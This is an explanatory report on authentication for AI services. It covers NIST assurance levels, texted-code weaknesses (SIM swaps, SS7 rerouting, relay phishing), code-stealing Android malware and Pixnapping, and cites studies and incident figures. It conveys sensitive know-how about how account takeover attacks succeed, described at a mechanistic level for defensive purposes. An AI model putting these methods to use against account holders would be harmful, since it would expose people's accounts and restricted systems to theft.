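# Authentication for AI accounts, model weights and cloud compute

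## What does signing in prove, and how is its strength graded?

Authentication is how an online service checks that the person or program signing in controls the credential tied to an account, such as a password, a phone or a cryptographic key. Companies that sell AI depend on it when subscribers sign in to chat assistants, when programs call models over the internet, when engineers open the consoles from which their firms rent computing power, and when the few developer staff allowed to do so access the files that make up a model.

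Suppose a developer gives only a few partner firms access to a model with strong hacking skills, and a thief steals the password of an engineer at one of them. If the password is the only check, the thief can sign in and run the model. If the developer also texts a one-time code to the engineer's phone, the thief must divert the phone number, read the phone's messages, or lure the engineer to a fake site and pass the code on within minutes. If the code comes from an app instead, diverting the phone number no longer helps, but the fake site still works. With a passkey, a cryptographic key pair that works only with the developer's real site, the engineer has no code to type, so the thief must get access to the device or cloud account that holds the key, or to a browser session the engineer has already opened. The engineer may have shown a passport when joining the programme, but that doesn't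 stop the thief, because sign-in doesn't check it again. The thief can do less with the account if it can run the model only from the partner's network or only up to a daily quota.

That example involves three separate functions. Identity proofing checks which real person or organisation is behind an account, authentication checks that whoever is signing in is entitled to use it, and authorisation settles what a signed-in account may do. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard for online services, describes authentication as showing that whoever wants access controls the secrets tied to the account. This gives reasonable assurance that a returning customer is the same one who used the account before. It need not reveal a name, and NIST accepts anonymous or pseudonymous accounts when a service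 doesn't need the real identity.

The distinction between authentication and identity proofing determines which remedy fits which attack. In an account takeover, an attacker gains use of someone else's account, and stronger authentication is the remedy. A fake account is one the attacker opened under a false or borrowed identity. Stronger authentication doesn't prevent this, because someone who opens two hundred accounts under invented names holds the right password, and any required key, for each one. Identity proofing makes those accounts harder to open, but it does little for an honest customer whose password has leaked, unless the company repeats the identity check before restoring a lost account. Asking every customer for a passport after a wave of takeovers therefore inconveniences them without closing the route the attackers used.

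An incident from April 2026 fits neither description. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview since the day the company announced that it would release the model to a limited number of companies for testing. Anthropic describes the model as able to enable dangerous cyberattacks. The group reportedly got in through the credentials of a forum member who worked for an outside contractor (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's earlier practices (Fortune, 2026). The story relies on one anonymous person, supported by documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating, and saw no sign of activity beyond the contractor's environment.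 If the story is right, nobody stole a password. A stronger sign-in might have made the access harder to pass around, but it would not have kept the contractor out. Temoshok and colleagues say that their levels protect against theft of credentials, and that few technical controls can detect or prevent willing sharing. Protection against sharing therefore has to come mainly from authorisation, which limits what a contractor's account can reach.

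### From enrolment to recovery

When the engineer enrols, the service ties a first authenticator to the account. This is the password, phone or key that the engineer will later prove they control. Adding another authenticator later is risky, because an intruder who briefly gains access to an open session could register their own key and keep the account. Temoshok and colleagues therefore require the user to sign in first, at either the highest level the account supports or the level at which the new authenticator will be used, whichever is lower. The provider must then notify the user of the change through a separate channel.

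Users sign in with one or more factors, each of which is something they know, something they have, or a bodily trait. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) combines at least two different kinds, so two passwords still count as one factor. NIST's current rules require at least 15 characters for a password used alone and at least eight for one used with a second factor. Services must reject common and leaked passwords, and must no longer require a mix of character types or a new password every few months.

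Each guess at a random six-digit code has a one-in-a-million chance of being right. The guidelines cap consecutive failures at 100 per account, so an attacker's total chance of guessing a code for any one account is about one in ten thousand. That risk is acceptably low for a single account, but an attacker who already had valid passwords for a million accounts could expect to get into about a hundred of them.

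Temoshok and colleagues restrict or reject several familiar methods. They accept a biometric only together with a physical device, because faces and fingerprints are not secrets (anyone can photograph a face), and they reject voice comparison outright. They forbid sign-in codes by email, because a password alone may open the mailbox. They have also dropped the method in which a user compares two numbers and taps to approve, because attackers learned to send repeated requests until the user approved one.

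Once the service has verified the engineer's factors, it issues a session token, a secret that the browser or app stores, usually in a cookie, and sends with each later request as proof of the sign-in. Anyone who copies a plain token can use it until it expires, so the guidelines limit how long sessions last. An emerging specification for device-bound sessions makes a copied token less useful by having the browser prove possession of a secret each time. An access token that lets another application act for the user can also remain valid long after the user has left.

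Recovery is the last stage, and Temoshok and colleagues call it the weak point of many sign-in systems. People lose phones and forget passwords, call centres cost money, and companies fall back on cheaper, weaker checks. Under the guidelines, the owner of an account that supports two-factor sign-in can recover it with two recovery codes obtained by different methods, with one recovery code and one authenticator they still have, or by repeating the identity check. The provider may email a recovery code, which stays valid for 24 hours, but may not email a sign-in code. Because a password is an authenticator, on a plain reading the thief with the engineer's password would need only one code from the engineer's mailbox to reach the point of registering a new key. The same rule covers an account that signs in with a hardware-held key if the owner went through one of the two lighter identity checks.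 After the strictest check, the provider must compare a biometric with one that it took in person.

To counter this, the guidelines require a notice to the addresses on file, which helps if the engineer reads it in time and the thief does not control all of them. An attacker will take the easiest route into an account, so the account is only as strong as its weakest route. A developer that adds passkeys but keeps the texted code as a fallback makes signing in more convenient for honest users, but does not make the thief's task harder until it removes or strengthens the fallback.

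### The three authentication levels

NIST released revision 4 of the guidelines in July 2025, the first major revision since 2017. It grades sign-ins on three authentication assurance levels, AAL1 to AAL3. The last row of the table draws on NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, the part of the guidelines that helps an organisation choose a level.

| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user must prove | One factor | Two different factors | Two different factors, one of them a cryptographic key |
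| Phishing-resistant method | Optional | Service must offer one | Compulsory |
| May software copy the key to another device? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Time before a new sign-in | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours, or 1 hour idle (recommended) | 12 hours (compulsory), or 15 minutes idle (recommended) |
| Typical use | No personal information on show | Users see or change their own personal information, or see limited company information | Highly sensitive records, or privileged access whose abuse could be a major incident |

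A long password alone reaches AAL1. A password with a code from a text message or an app reaches AAL2. A synced passkey, which a cloud account copies between the user's devices, also reaches AAL2 if the user unlocks it with a PIN or a biometric. It cannot reach AAL3, which requires a key that cannot leave its hardware. A security key, a small device that holds such a key in a chip, reaches AAL3 when used with a password or a PIN.

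The middle level, AAL2, therefore covers sign-in methods of very different strength. It includes both texted codes and synced passkeys, though a fake site can collect a texted code and has no use for a synced passkey. A customer who hears "We meet AAL2" learns little about which of the two protects the account. The two methods differ in phishing resistance. Temoshok and colleagues call a method phishing-resistant if its protocol keeps the user's secrets, and any valid proof made from them, away from an impostor site "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". This must hold however the user reached the fake site.

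The definition rules out every code that a person types in. Nothing ties a typed code to the session in which the user typed it, so an impostor can pass it to the real site (relay phishing). Training people to inspect web addresses does not make typed codes qualify, because the definition does not count alertness as a defence. Passkeys qualify because the proof depends on the site's authenticated domain name. The property covers only the act of signing in, not the token that the service issues afterwards or the recovery desk.

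At AAL2, a service must offer a phishing-resistant method and should encourage customers to use it, but customers may decline. Federal agencies, however, must require such methods for their own staff, contractors and partners. Offering a phishing-resistant method protects much less against account takeover than requiring one, because a phisher who has a customer's password will attack whichever method the customer chose.

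### Texted codes as a restricted method

In the guidelines, Temoshok and colleagues also define a category of "restricted" authenticators, which NIST still allows but no longer fully trusts. The only ones are codes sent over the public telephone network, by text message or voice call. A service may use them towards AAL2, but it must first assess and accept the risk and acknowledge that the risk will probably grow.

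The provider must therefore offer every user at least one unrestricted alternative at the same level, and give them meaningful notice of the dangers and the alternatives. Its risk assessment must cover any additional risks to users and to the services that rely on the sign-in. It must also have a written migration plan for when NIST stops accepting texted codes.

Changing the phone number that receives codes counts as adding a new authenticator and requires the same checks as adding a key. Before sending a code, the provider should also look for warning signs such as a recent SIM change or the transfer of the number to another phone company. This check is only recommended, even though an attacker who has taken over the number receives every code sent to it.

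NIST still allows texted codes because some government services for the public need them. A tax office, for example, cannot turn away a citizen who has only an old mobile phone. This reason applies to some extent to a chat assistant with a very large public, but hardly at all to a restricted model with a few corporate customers, because its developer could mail each user a security key.

### Whom the guidelines bind, and what there is to protect

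Identity proofing has its own parallel scale, IAL1 to IAL3. NIST designed IAL1 to counter invented identities and attacks that scale easily, IAL2 to counter targeted attacks that use simple forgeries, and IAL3 to counter sophisticated forgery and deception. For each group of users, an organisation rates how much harm an intruder could do as a member (low, moderate or high) and uses the rating to set initial levels for proofing and authentication. It can then adjust each level separately, but must document its reasons.

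Federal online services have to follow this process. NIST says private companies and state or local governments "may consider" the standards where appropriate, so the guidelines by themselves don't oblige an AI developer to do anything for its ordinary customers. They do give developers public terms for stating what they require of users, which lets outsiders check those claims.

Starting from harm also works well for AI. NIST tells organisations to count the damage to people who never use the service, and gives the example of an intruder in a system that controls a power plant. When a thief takes over a consumer chat account, most of the harm falls on its owner, whose conversations and files are exposed. When the account gives access to a restricted model, the harm falls mainly on the people the thief uses the model against, and the account holder may lose nothing. An intruder in a cloud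 console, the web page where a firm manages its rented computers, can run up bills in the firm's name and may be able to reach whatever the firm stores there, including models.

Theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is an even harder case because anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. Later sign-in checks, quotas and account cancellations therefore can't stop the thief.

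A program can also sign in through a programming interface (API) with no person present, by sending a long secret string called an API key to prove which account it belongs to. NIST notes that its digital identity guidelines do not explicitly address authentication between machines, or access to APIs on a user's behalf. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats*, Ryan Galluzzo, a co-author of the guidelines, named software agents as perhaps the next great problem in digital identity. He said that MFA means something very different for a machine than for a person, and that NIST was still exploring whether existing standards could be adapted or whether agents would need new ones.

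## How are texted codes stolen without touching the phone?

A service texts a code to check that the person signing in has a particular phone, but a correct code shows only that the person knows what was sent to that phone's number. An attacker can therefore pass the check by reading the message in transit, receiving it in the owner's place, or persuading the owner to share it.

### The path of a text message

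Suppose the engineer from the earlier example signs in to the restricted model. The developer's system generates a random six-digit code to text to the engineer's phone. Few online services connect directly to phone companies, so the system hands the text to a messaging provider, a firm that sends texts in bulk for other firms. The provider may have a contract with the engineer's phone company, or it may pass the text to another intermediary with a cheaper route. Encryption can protect the text from outsiders as it moves between firms, but every firm in the chain can read it, along with the recipient's number and usually the name of the sending service.

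At the phone company, a message centre stores the text and looks up in the subscriber database which part of the network currently serves that number. If the engineer is abroad, both the lookup and the text cross the signalling network that links phone companies worldwide. The text then goes to a radio mast and on to the handset. Phone networks normally encrypt the radio link, but the oldest do so weakly, and a nearby attacker can exploit this with equipment that imitates a mast. The text has no end-to-end encryption, so an insider or intruder at any of these firms may be able to read it. Once it reaches the handset, malware with permission to read texts can collect the code, as the next section explains.

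### SIM swaps

A phone company delivers calls and texts to the SIM card linked to the number in its records. The company must be able to change that link because people lose phones and break cards. In a SIM swap, an attacker poses as the customer and gets the company to link the number to a card the attacker holds. The victim's phone loses service, and the next code goes to the attacker. In a related fraud, the port-out, the attacker moves the number to a different phone company. Port-outs can take days, whereas swaps usually take two hours at most and often happen immediately.

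*An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) is the best public test of how hard it is to talk a phone company into a SIM swap. The Princeton researchers invented ten customers and opened a prepaid account for each of them at each of five US companies, 50 accounts in all. After at least a week of ordinary calls and texts on each line, research assistants phoned customer service between May and July 2019, said the SIM seemed faulty, and asked to move the number to a new SIM. They used only the customer's name and phone number, which a stranger could easily learn. When asked for more, they said they had forgotten or gave a wrong answer.

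The research assistants succeeded in 39 of 50 attempts to have a customer's number moved to a new SIM card. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon each approved all ten requests, Tracfone approved six of ten, and US Mobile approved three of ten. In 21 of the successful calls the assistant passed by naming recently dialled numbers, and in nine by giving details of the last payment. An outsider can pass either check, by tricking the customer into making a call or by making a small payment to the account. In the other nine successful calls, all to Tracfone and US Mobile, the staff never authenticated the caller.

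The companies also used stronger checks, such as a PIN, but Lee and colleagues found that callers who failed them could still get the swap by answering one easier question correctly, even after several wrong answers. Some staff gave out parts of the answers, and one told the caller whether each guess at a date was getting closer.

We can't infer today's success rate from these results. They are seven years old, and T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to identify customers. They also cover only prepaid lines, then about a fifth of US connections. A follow-up tested contract accounts, but only one at each of three companies, so it gives at most a tentative sign that some had stronger checks.

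The researchers then examined 145 websites that offered texted codes and found 17 where a SIM swap alone was enough to take over an account. Those sites used texts both to reset a forgotten password and as the second factor, so anyone who controlled the phone number could get past both. Seven sites enrolled users in texted codes without telling them, and kept them enrolled even if they chose another method. Nine of the 17 companies had not fixed the flaw when the researchers published, although the researchers had tried to warn them.

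Police figures give some idea of how often people report the crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists these for SIM swaps:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,075 | 982 | 971 |
| Reported losses | $48.8 million | $26.0 million | $17.4 million |

Losses fell by almost two thirds while complaints fell by a tenth. The drop could reflect better checks at phone companies or a few very large thefts in 2023, and the totals don't show which. They also leave out victims who didn't complain, and a complaint about an emptied bank account may be filed under another category. The loss figures are a particularly poor guide to the theft of AI accounts, because a thief who reads someone's chat history or runs a restricted model may take no money from the victim.

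### Interception between phone companies and at message carriers

A thief with access to the signalling network can redirect a victim's texts without calling customer service. Phone companies designed the network's older protocols, known as SS7, for a small group of operators that trusted one another, and many networks still act on requests they can't fully verify. The thief can get the victim's phone company to register the victim as roaming on another network, and the company then sends the victim's texts there. The SIM card never changes, so the victim has less warning than in a SIM swap.

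In 2017 the German operator O2-Telefónica confirmed that thieves had used this method to redirect bank codes and withdraw money from customers' accounts, after obtaining the banking passwords. Phone companies can filter suspicious signalling requests, and an attacker needs a connection that an operator has leased out, sold or failed to secure. These obstacles make the attack a more plausible threat to an engineer with access to a restricted model than to most people who use a chat assistant.

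Texted codes are exposed when they are routed between phone companies. A code that a phone company texts to its own customer over its own network avoids this exposure, and Lee and colleagues counted such codes as a secure way for a phone company to check a caller. An AI developer can't do the same, because it has to reach customers of every phone company.

Codes can also be exposed at the companies that deliver the texts. In June 2025, Bloomberg Businessweek and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports described records of about a million texts from June 2023 that contained sign-in codes and had passed through Fink Telecom Services, a small Swiss company that had worked with surveillance firms. The senders included large technology companies and banks. Fink said it did not interfere with the traffic it carried. The records show that it could have read the codes, but not that it used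 or sold any of them. A service can choose its first messaging provider, but that provider may subcontract delivery to companies the service has never vetted.

### Relay phishing

Relay phishing needs no access to the phone network. The engineer receives an email that seems to come from the developer and follows a link to a page that looks like the usual sign-in page. The page runs on the attacker's server, which has a connection open to the real site. When the engineer types the password, the attacker's server submits it to the real site, which then texts a code to the engineer's phone.

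The text with the code is genuine and arrives when the engineer expects it. The fake page asks for the code, the engineer types it, and the attacker's server submits it to the real site within seconds. Because the password and code are both correct, the real site issues a session token to the computer that sent them, which is the attacker's. The fake page can keep showing content from the real site, so the engineer may notice nothing. Meanwhile, the attacker uses the account until the session expires or the developer ends it.

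Codes from an app fail in the same way. When the engineer sets up the app, the service and the phone store a shared secret, K. To produce a code, the phone takes the time t (in seconds since a fixed date), counts how many 30-second intervals have passed, and combines that count with the secret:

code = HMAC(K, ⌊t / 30⌋), shortened to six digits

HMAC is a standard function that mixes a key with a message so nobody without the key can predict the result. The service does the same calculation and compares the two codes. Since no text message is sent to the phone, SIM swaps, false roaming requests and dishonest messaging firms don't help a thief get the code.

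However, the formula doesn't include the website, so the phone computes the same six digits whether the engineer is looking at the real site or a copy. The real site can't tell who submitted them. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) points out that a code-generating app cannot detect which domain its user is visiting, a gap that security keys close.

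App codes change every 30 to 60 seconds, while a texted code may stay valid for hours or even days. The shorter life stops a phisher from collecting codes to use later, but makes little difference if the phisher's server forwards them immediately.

Some services replace the code with a prompt on the phone to approve the sign-in. An attacker can relay that too, because the user is expecting a prompt and may tap "Yes". A prompt can show the location and type of the computer signing in, which gives a careful user a chance to refuse. That chance doesn't count as phishing resistance under NIST's definition, because it depends on the user's vigilance.

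FBI figures suggest that criminals make more money by tricking customers than by stealing their phone numbers. The bureau reports about 4,700 complaints of account takeover in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, roughly twenty times the losses from SIM swaps. Its warning about account takeover describes criminals who pose as a bank's support staff. The totals don't separate out the victims who handed over a code.

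### How much protection a texted code still gives

Texted codes still help against an attacker who has only a list of leaked passwords, because that attacker isn't running a fake site where victims would enter the code. Two large studies, one at Google and one at Microsoft, measured how often a second check stopped attempts to break into real accounts.

Google asks for extra proof when a sign-in looks suspicious, such as one from a new country. Doerfler's team, from Google and New York University, matched sign-in records from February to May 2018 with separate evidence of who was attacking which accounts. Their data covered 300,000 of these challenges put to bots, 50,867 put to phishers, and 453 put to attackers who had singled out their victims, across 214 accounts. The table gives the percentage of challenges that attackers did not pass, with the margin of error at 95% confidence. A dash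 means fewer than ten cases.

| Challenge | Bots | Phishers | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code from an app | 100 ± 3 | 94 ± 7 | – |
| Approval prompt on a phone | 100 ± 1 | 99 ± 1 | 90 ± 9 |
| Texted code | 100 ± 1 | 96 ± 1 | 76 ± 6 |
| Code from the phone's settings | 100 ± 7 | 100 ± 5 | – |
| Security key | 100 ± 25 | 100 ± 28 | – |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 100 ± 1 | 92 ± 3 | – |
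| Date the account was opened | – | 91 ± 5 | 100 ± 22 |
| Naming the backup email address | 73 ± 2 | 68 ± 1 | 79 ± 26 |
| Naming the phone number on file | 100 ± 16 | 26 ± 1 | 50 ± 20 |
| Last sign-in location | 100 ± 28 | 10 ± 2 | – |
| Printed backup code | – | – | – |
| Security question | – | 93 ± 4 | – |
| Code sent to any email address | – | 61 ± 5 | – |
| Code sent to any phone | 100 ± 1 | 45 ± 2 | – |

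The phishers already had valid passwords, so a password alone would not have stopped them. Texted codes stopped 96% of their attempts. App codes did no better and, given their wide margin of error, may have done worse. That fits how the attack works, since a relay defeats both kinds of code. Prompts stopped slightly more attempts than texted codes did, and the difference was statistically significant. Doerfler and colleagues suggest that the sign-in details on the prompt helped people refuse. They add that it may also have mattered that texted codes stay valid longer and that some attackers deceive phone companies.

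The results for targeted attackers matter most to the developer of a restricted model. Nearly one in four texted-code challenges failed to stop them, and they tried repeatedly, with successful campaigns involving up to nine challenges. If each attempt had an independent 24% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed about two times in three. Real attempts on the same person aren't independent, so this is only a rough illustration, but it shows why a per-attempt rate overstates the protection against an attacker who keeps trying. The security-key results have wide margins of error because they rest on very few cases. Only two of the targeted attacks met a security key, and both attacks failed.

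The prevention rates also count attackers who gave up or tried another challenge, as 38% of phishers did when Google asked for a texted code. Google chose which challenge to show, usually the strongest the account supported, so the rows cover dissimilar groups of users. The researchers also warn that some bots may only have been checking whether a password worked, which would make bots look less capable than they are.

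The Microsoft study, *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023), covers work accounts, the kind that an AI developer's corporate customers use. It started from accounts that showed suspicious activity between April and September 2022 on Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's sign-in service for organisations. Specialists reviewed a sample of sessions by hand and confirmed 1,525 break-ins on accounts with MFA and 15,195 on accounts without it.

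Microsoft could not review every account, so the researchers scaled these counts up with a method epidemiologists use for under-reported conditions. They used random samples of all accounts to estimate what fraction of break-ins the manual review had caught, then divided the confirmed count by that fraction. For accounts with MFA, the fraction was about 2.6%, which gives around 59,000 break-ins, or 0.0079% of such accounts. For accounts without MFA, they estimated about 7.1 million break-ins, or 1.0071%. The risk was therefore 99.22% lower with MFA.

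That figure compares accounts that had MFA with accounts that did not, and some of the 99% may be due to more careful administrators, since the organisations that used MFA probably took other precautions as well. A second analysis avoids part of this problem by looking only at accounts under attack. Of 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked, it covers the 7,861 that had MFA and where someone had tried to use the stolen password. MFA failed in 1.44% of these cases. The failure rate was 1.66% for texted codes, 0.99% for codes from Microsoft's app and 0.97% for notifications in the app. These rates are based on only about 113 break-ins in total, and the analysis includes no margins of error for the individual rates and no results for security keys.

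Attacks that use leaked passwords are also the easiest for a second factor to stop, because the thief usually has no way to ask the owner for a code. The researchers concluded from Google's 2018 data that bots lacked real-time access to codes, but criminals can now get that access through relay kits rented by subscription. Some kits were already on sale in 2022, when Microsoft collected its data, but its study doesn't separate out attacks that used them, and neither study covers the four years since. The results against reused passwords probably still hold. The 96% figure for phishing very likely overstates how well texted or app codes work today, but neither study lets us estimate by how much.

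### Letting the phone company vouch for the user

One proposed replacement for texted codes still uses the phone number but sends no text. When a phone is using mobile data, the phone company knows which subscriber the connection belongs to, and a website can ask it to confirm this. The user sees a partly hidden version of their own number and taps a button. The phone company then gives the page a short-lived token, which the website's server exchanges for the full number. China's three main phone companies all offer this kind of sign-in, and Vodafone, Orange, Telefónica and AT&T offer similar number checks.

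In *One Click to Leak*, a paper for a November 2026 computer security conference, Huang, Liu and colleagues measured how websites had implemented this method. Working with the Chinese search company Baidu, they found 116,852 pages on 729 domains that used it over one year, and 73.6% of the pages had at least one serious weakness. On 69.4% of the pages, any visitor could read the credentials that the website uses to identify itself to the phone company, so a malicious site could copy them and pose as that website. On 27.1%, the phone company issued a powerful token before the user had tapped anything. Phone companies also struggled to tell which website was making a request, especially for the 31.8% of domains that bought the service through a reseller.

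Together these weaknesses let a malicious page learn the phone number of anyone who visits it over mobile data. The researchers confirmed the core of the attack with their own SIM cards by capturing tokens in one session, submitting them from another, and getting the verified numbers back. They say the same method can also be used to sign in as the victim. They linked 101 websites to this kind of abuse, and data from one platform that police had seized showed that it had collected 14,100 numbers in three days. Lee's callers needed only a name and a phone number to start a SIM swap.

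Huang and colleagues recommend that phone companies issue tokens only after the user agrees, replace the fixed credentials with short-lived ones, and ask the user to type the hidden digits of the number. At least 148 of the affected sites have since adopted such defences. Typing the digits stops a script that doesn't know the number, but it would do little against an attacker who already has the engineer's number and only needs the token. A SIM swap also still works, because the new card gives the thief the victim's mobile connection. Huang and colleagues' data come from China, and they expect practice to differ elsewhere. They regard their counts as minimums, since malicious scripts can hide from scanners.

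### Who has dropped texted codes

A 2016 draft of NIST's guidelines deprecated texted codes, but a year later NIST classed them as restricted, a status they still have. In December 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency advised officials and other likely targets to stop using texted codes.

Bank regulators have gone from giving advice on one-time codes to setting deadlines for phasing them out. In July 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the country's banking association announced that, within three months, major retail banks would phase out one-time codes at sign-in for customers who had activated a digital token in the bank's app. Other customers could keep using codes. Press reports in 2025 said that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates had told banks to stop sending codes by text and email by March 2026. Approving sign-ins in a bank's app prevents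 the theft of codes through the phone network, but an attacker who relays a customer's sign-in to the real bank can still trigger the approval request.

People usually manage to sign in with texted codes, which gives services a practical reason to keep sending them. Doerfler and colleagues found that Google users who had turned on two-factor sign-in passed 82% of texted-code challenges, compared with 76% for prompts, 75% for app codes and 67% for security keys.

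In March 2023, the social network X withdrew texted codes for everyone except paying subscribers. It gave other users about a month to switch to an app or a security key. X turned off two-factor sign-in for those who didn't switch, leaving them with only a password, which is far weaker protection than a texted code, according to Microsoft's figures.

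## What can malware on a phone steal, and which sign-in methods survive it?

A malicious app on the victim's phone copies the sign-in code from a text message and sends it to the thief. Better checks at the phone company don't stop this, because the text was delivered correctly. In a SIM swap or a false roaming request, the text is diverted before it reaches the victim's phone.

Android, which runs on most of the world's phones, isolates each app in a sandbox with its own system identity, so one app can't open another's files. Malware makers seldom need to break the sandbox, because they can persuade the phone's owner to grant their app a permission that Android provides for legitimate apps.

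### What each permission gives an attacker

Messaging apps need permission to read text messages, which lets an app see stored texts and receive every new one as it arrives. A malicious app with this permission gets every sign-in code sent by text, usually with the name of the service that sent it. The permission doesn't let the app read codes from an authenticator app or operate the phone.

An Android app with notification access receives every notification that other apps post, according to Khinda (2026) in *Exploiting PendingIntent Provenance Confusion to Spoof Android SDK Authentication*. Smartwatch apps use this access to show alerts on the wrist. A thief can use it to collect texted codes, as well as emailed or chat-app codes that appear in notifications. The owner has to turn the access on in the phone's settings. Khinda lists several malware families that abuse it, including Aberebot,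 which targets banking apps, and OtpSteal, which collects one-time codes.

Each notification that a user can tap also carries a token that triggers an action in the name of the app that created it. Khinda built a test app on Android 14 that took these tokens and used them to pose as the original app. This worked every time against services that checked only who had created the token. An app with notification access can therefore still do harm when the text of notifications is hidden.

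Attackers gain the most from Android's accessibility services, which are meant for people who can't easily see or touch the screen. A screen reader has to read the text in other apps, and a voice-control tool has to press their buttons. Malware with the same access can read the screen, record what the owner types, and tap and swipe on its own. ThreatFabric's *Exposing Crocodilus* describes malware that copies every account name and current code from the Google Authenticator screen and sends them to its operators. The operators can then control the phone remotely while the owner sees a black screen.

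Malware can steal a password by waiting until the owner opens a real app, then covering it with a copy of that app's sign-in page, where the owner types the password. Android has a separate permission for drawing over other apps, though malware with accessibility access may not need it. If the malware can also read texts, the attacker gets both the password and any sign-in code texted to that phone, since multi-factor authentication doesn't require its factors to come from different devices.

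### From installation to the stolen code

Song, Xiong and colleagues (2026) analyzed a code-stealing Android app from the IRATA family, which another analyst had described in 2022, in *From Signals to Behaviors*. The app is named "Hamrah Bank", Persian for "Mobile Bank", and impersonates Iran's Bank Mellat.

The victim installs and opens the app and sees a sign-in page with fields for a card number and a password. The page has no connection to the real bank. The app asks for permission to receive and read text messages, which may seem reasonable for a bank that texts codes. It also needs internet access, which Android grants without asking the owner.

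Once the victim agrees, Android notifies the app of every incoming text, even when the app isn't open. The app extracts the message and sender, adds an identifier for the phone, and sends everything to the attacker's server over an ordinary web connection, without showing anything on the screen.

Suppose the engineer with access to the restricted model had installed an app like this, and the attacker already had the engineer's password. When the attacker enters the password on the developer's real site, the developer texts the engineer a code, which can reach the attacker within seconds. Relay phishing requires the engineer to make a mistake during the attacker's sign-in, but here the engineer may have made the mistake months earlier by granting the app a permission.

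Six existing detection systems missed the app. Reading texts and sending data are both normal behaviour, and those systems either compared the app with patterns from past malware or examined its parts separately. Song and colleagues' system, PRAXIS, uses a language model to suggest what an app might be doing, then looks for code that would do it. It then checks whether the owner would know about the behaviour and whether the behaviour fits the app's stated purpose.

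On 300 malicious apps from 2024 to 2026, PRAXIS missed 11.7% and the other six missed between 27.3% and 56.0%. On 270 honest apps that request many sensitive permissions, PRAXIS wrongly flagged 13.0%, compared with 54.1% to 80.0% for the others. The developers of PRAXIS ran these tests themselves on a fairly small sample, but the false alarms suggest that an app store can't simply reject every app that asks for a dangerous combination of permissions. Most of the malicious behaviour PRAXIS missed was in content that apps load only while running, which can't be found by inspecting the installed code alone.

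### How common code-stealing apps are

The largest published count comes from the phone security company Zimperium, which tracked a campaign it called SMS Stealer. Zimperium's *Unmasking the SMS Stealer* reports more than 107,000 distinct malicious apps, which watched for one-time codes from over 600 services. The victims were in 113 countries, and the main targets were Russia and India. The campaign dates back to at least 2022, according to Zimperium (2024), and its operators found victims through fake advertisements and automated accounts on the messaging service Telegram. SecurityWeek's *Massive OTP-Stealing Android Malware Campaign Discovered* puts the number of those accounts at 2,600.

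These figures count malware files, not infected phones, and criminals can produce a slightly different file for every download. More than 99,000 of the samples were missing from available malware collections, so a scanner that only recognises known files would have missed them. Khinda assigns the 107,000 samples to a different family, Tria Stealer, which looks like a mix-up with Zimperium's count. Song and colleagues cite a more recent figure from the security company Kaspersky, which blocked 2.67 million mobile attacks in the first quarter of 2026, but that figure covers attacks of every kind.

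Newer malware families do more than forward texts. Crocodilus, which appeared in early 2025, can read the screen of an authenticator app. It can also collect text messages, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. ThaiCERT's *Crocodilus Banking Trojan Targets Android Users* (2025) reported that it posed as Google's Chrome browser and was active in Spain and Turkey. FjordPhantom attacks banking apps in East and Southeast Asia, and its operators must trick the victim into installing an extra component and switching on a malicious accessibility service.

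The reports on IRATA, Crocodilus and FjordPhantom describe attacks on banking and cryptocurrency customers, not on AI accounts. But IRATA forwards texts from any sender, and Crocodilus copies every code in the authenticator, so a thief targeting a bank customer may also receive the codes for a chat assistant or a cloud console. Whether the thief uses them depends on having the password and on what the access is worth.

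### How iPhones differ

iPhone owners can't make most of these mistakes. Apple offers no general permission that lets an ordinary app read the Messages inbox, see other apps' notifications, operate other apps or draw over them. The screen reader and voice-control tools that work across apps are Apple's own. The nearest exception is the spam filter. An owner who turns on a third-party filter lets the iPhone show it texts from unknown senders, and sign-in codes usually come from unknown senders. Apple restricts what the filter app can do with them, but the phone can pass them to the filter company's server for checking.

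An iPhone gives much less protection against an attacker who exploits flaws in its operating system. The Israeli company NSO Group sold governments spyware called Pegasus, which could take over an iPhone without the owner tapping anything. Such tools are expensive, so an engineer who has access to a restricted model is at greater risk from them than an ordinary subscriber.

### Reading the screen without any permission

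In October 2025, researchers published an Android attack called Pixnapping, which needs none of the permissions described above. Riccardo Paccagnella of Carnegie Mellon University compared it to letting any app take screenshots of other apps (ITPro, *This new Android attack could let hackers swipe 2FA codes*).

In a Pixnapping attack, the malicious app opens the target app and lays its own windows over it. It then makes the phone blur a small area of the picture and measures how long this takes. The time depends partly on the colours underneath, so the malicious app can reconstruct what the target app is showing by repeating the measurement. Researchers had stolen pixels from websites in a similar way since 2013. InfoQ (2025) reported that Pixnapping can also reach secrets that exist only on the phone, such as authenticator codes.

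The researchers tried to recover complete six-digit codes on five phones. *Hackers can steal 2FA codes and private messages from Android phones* quotes these results for Google's Pixel phones:

| | Pixel 6 | Pixel 7 | Pixel 8 | Pixel 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that recovered the whole code | 73% | 53% | 29% | 53% |
| Average time needed | 14.3 seconds | 25.8 seconds | 24.9 seconds | 25.3 seconds |

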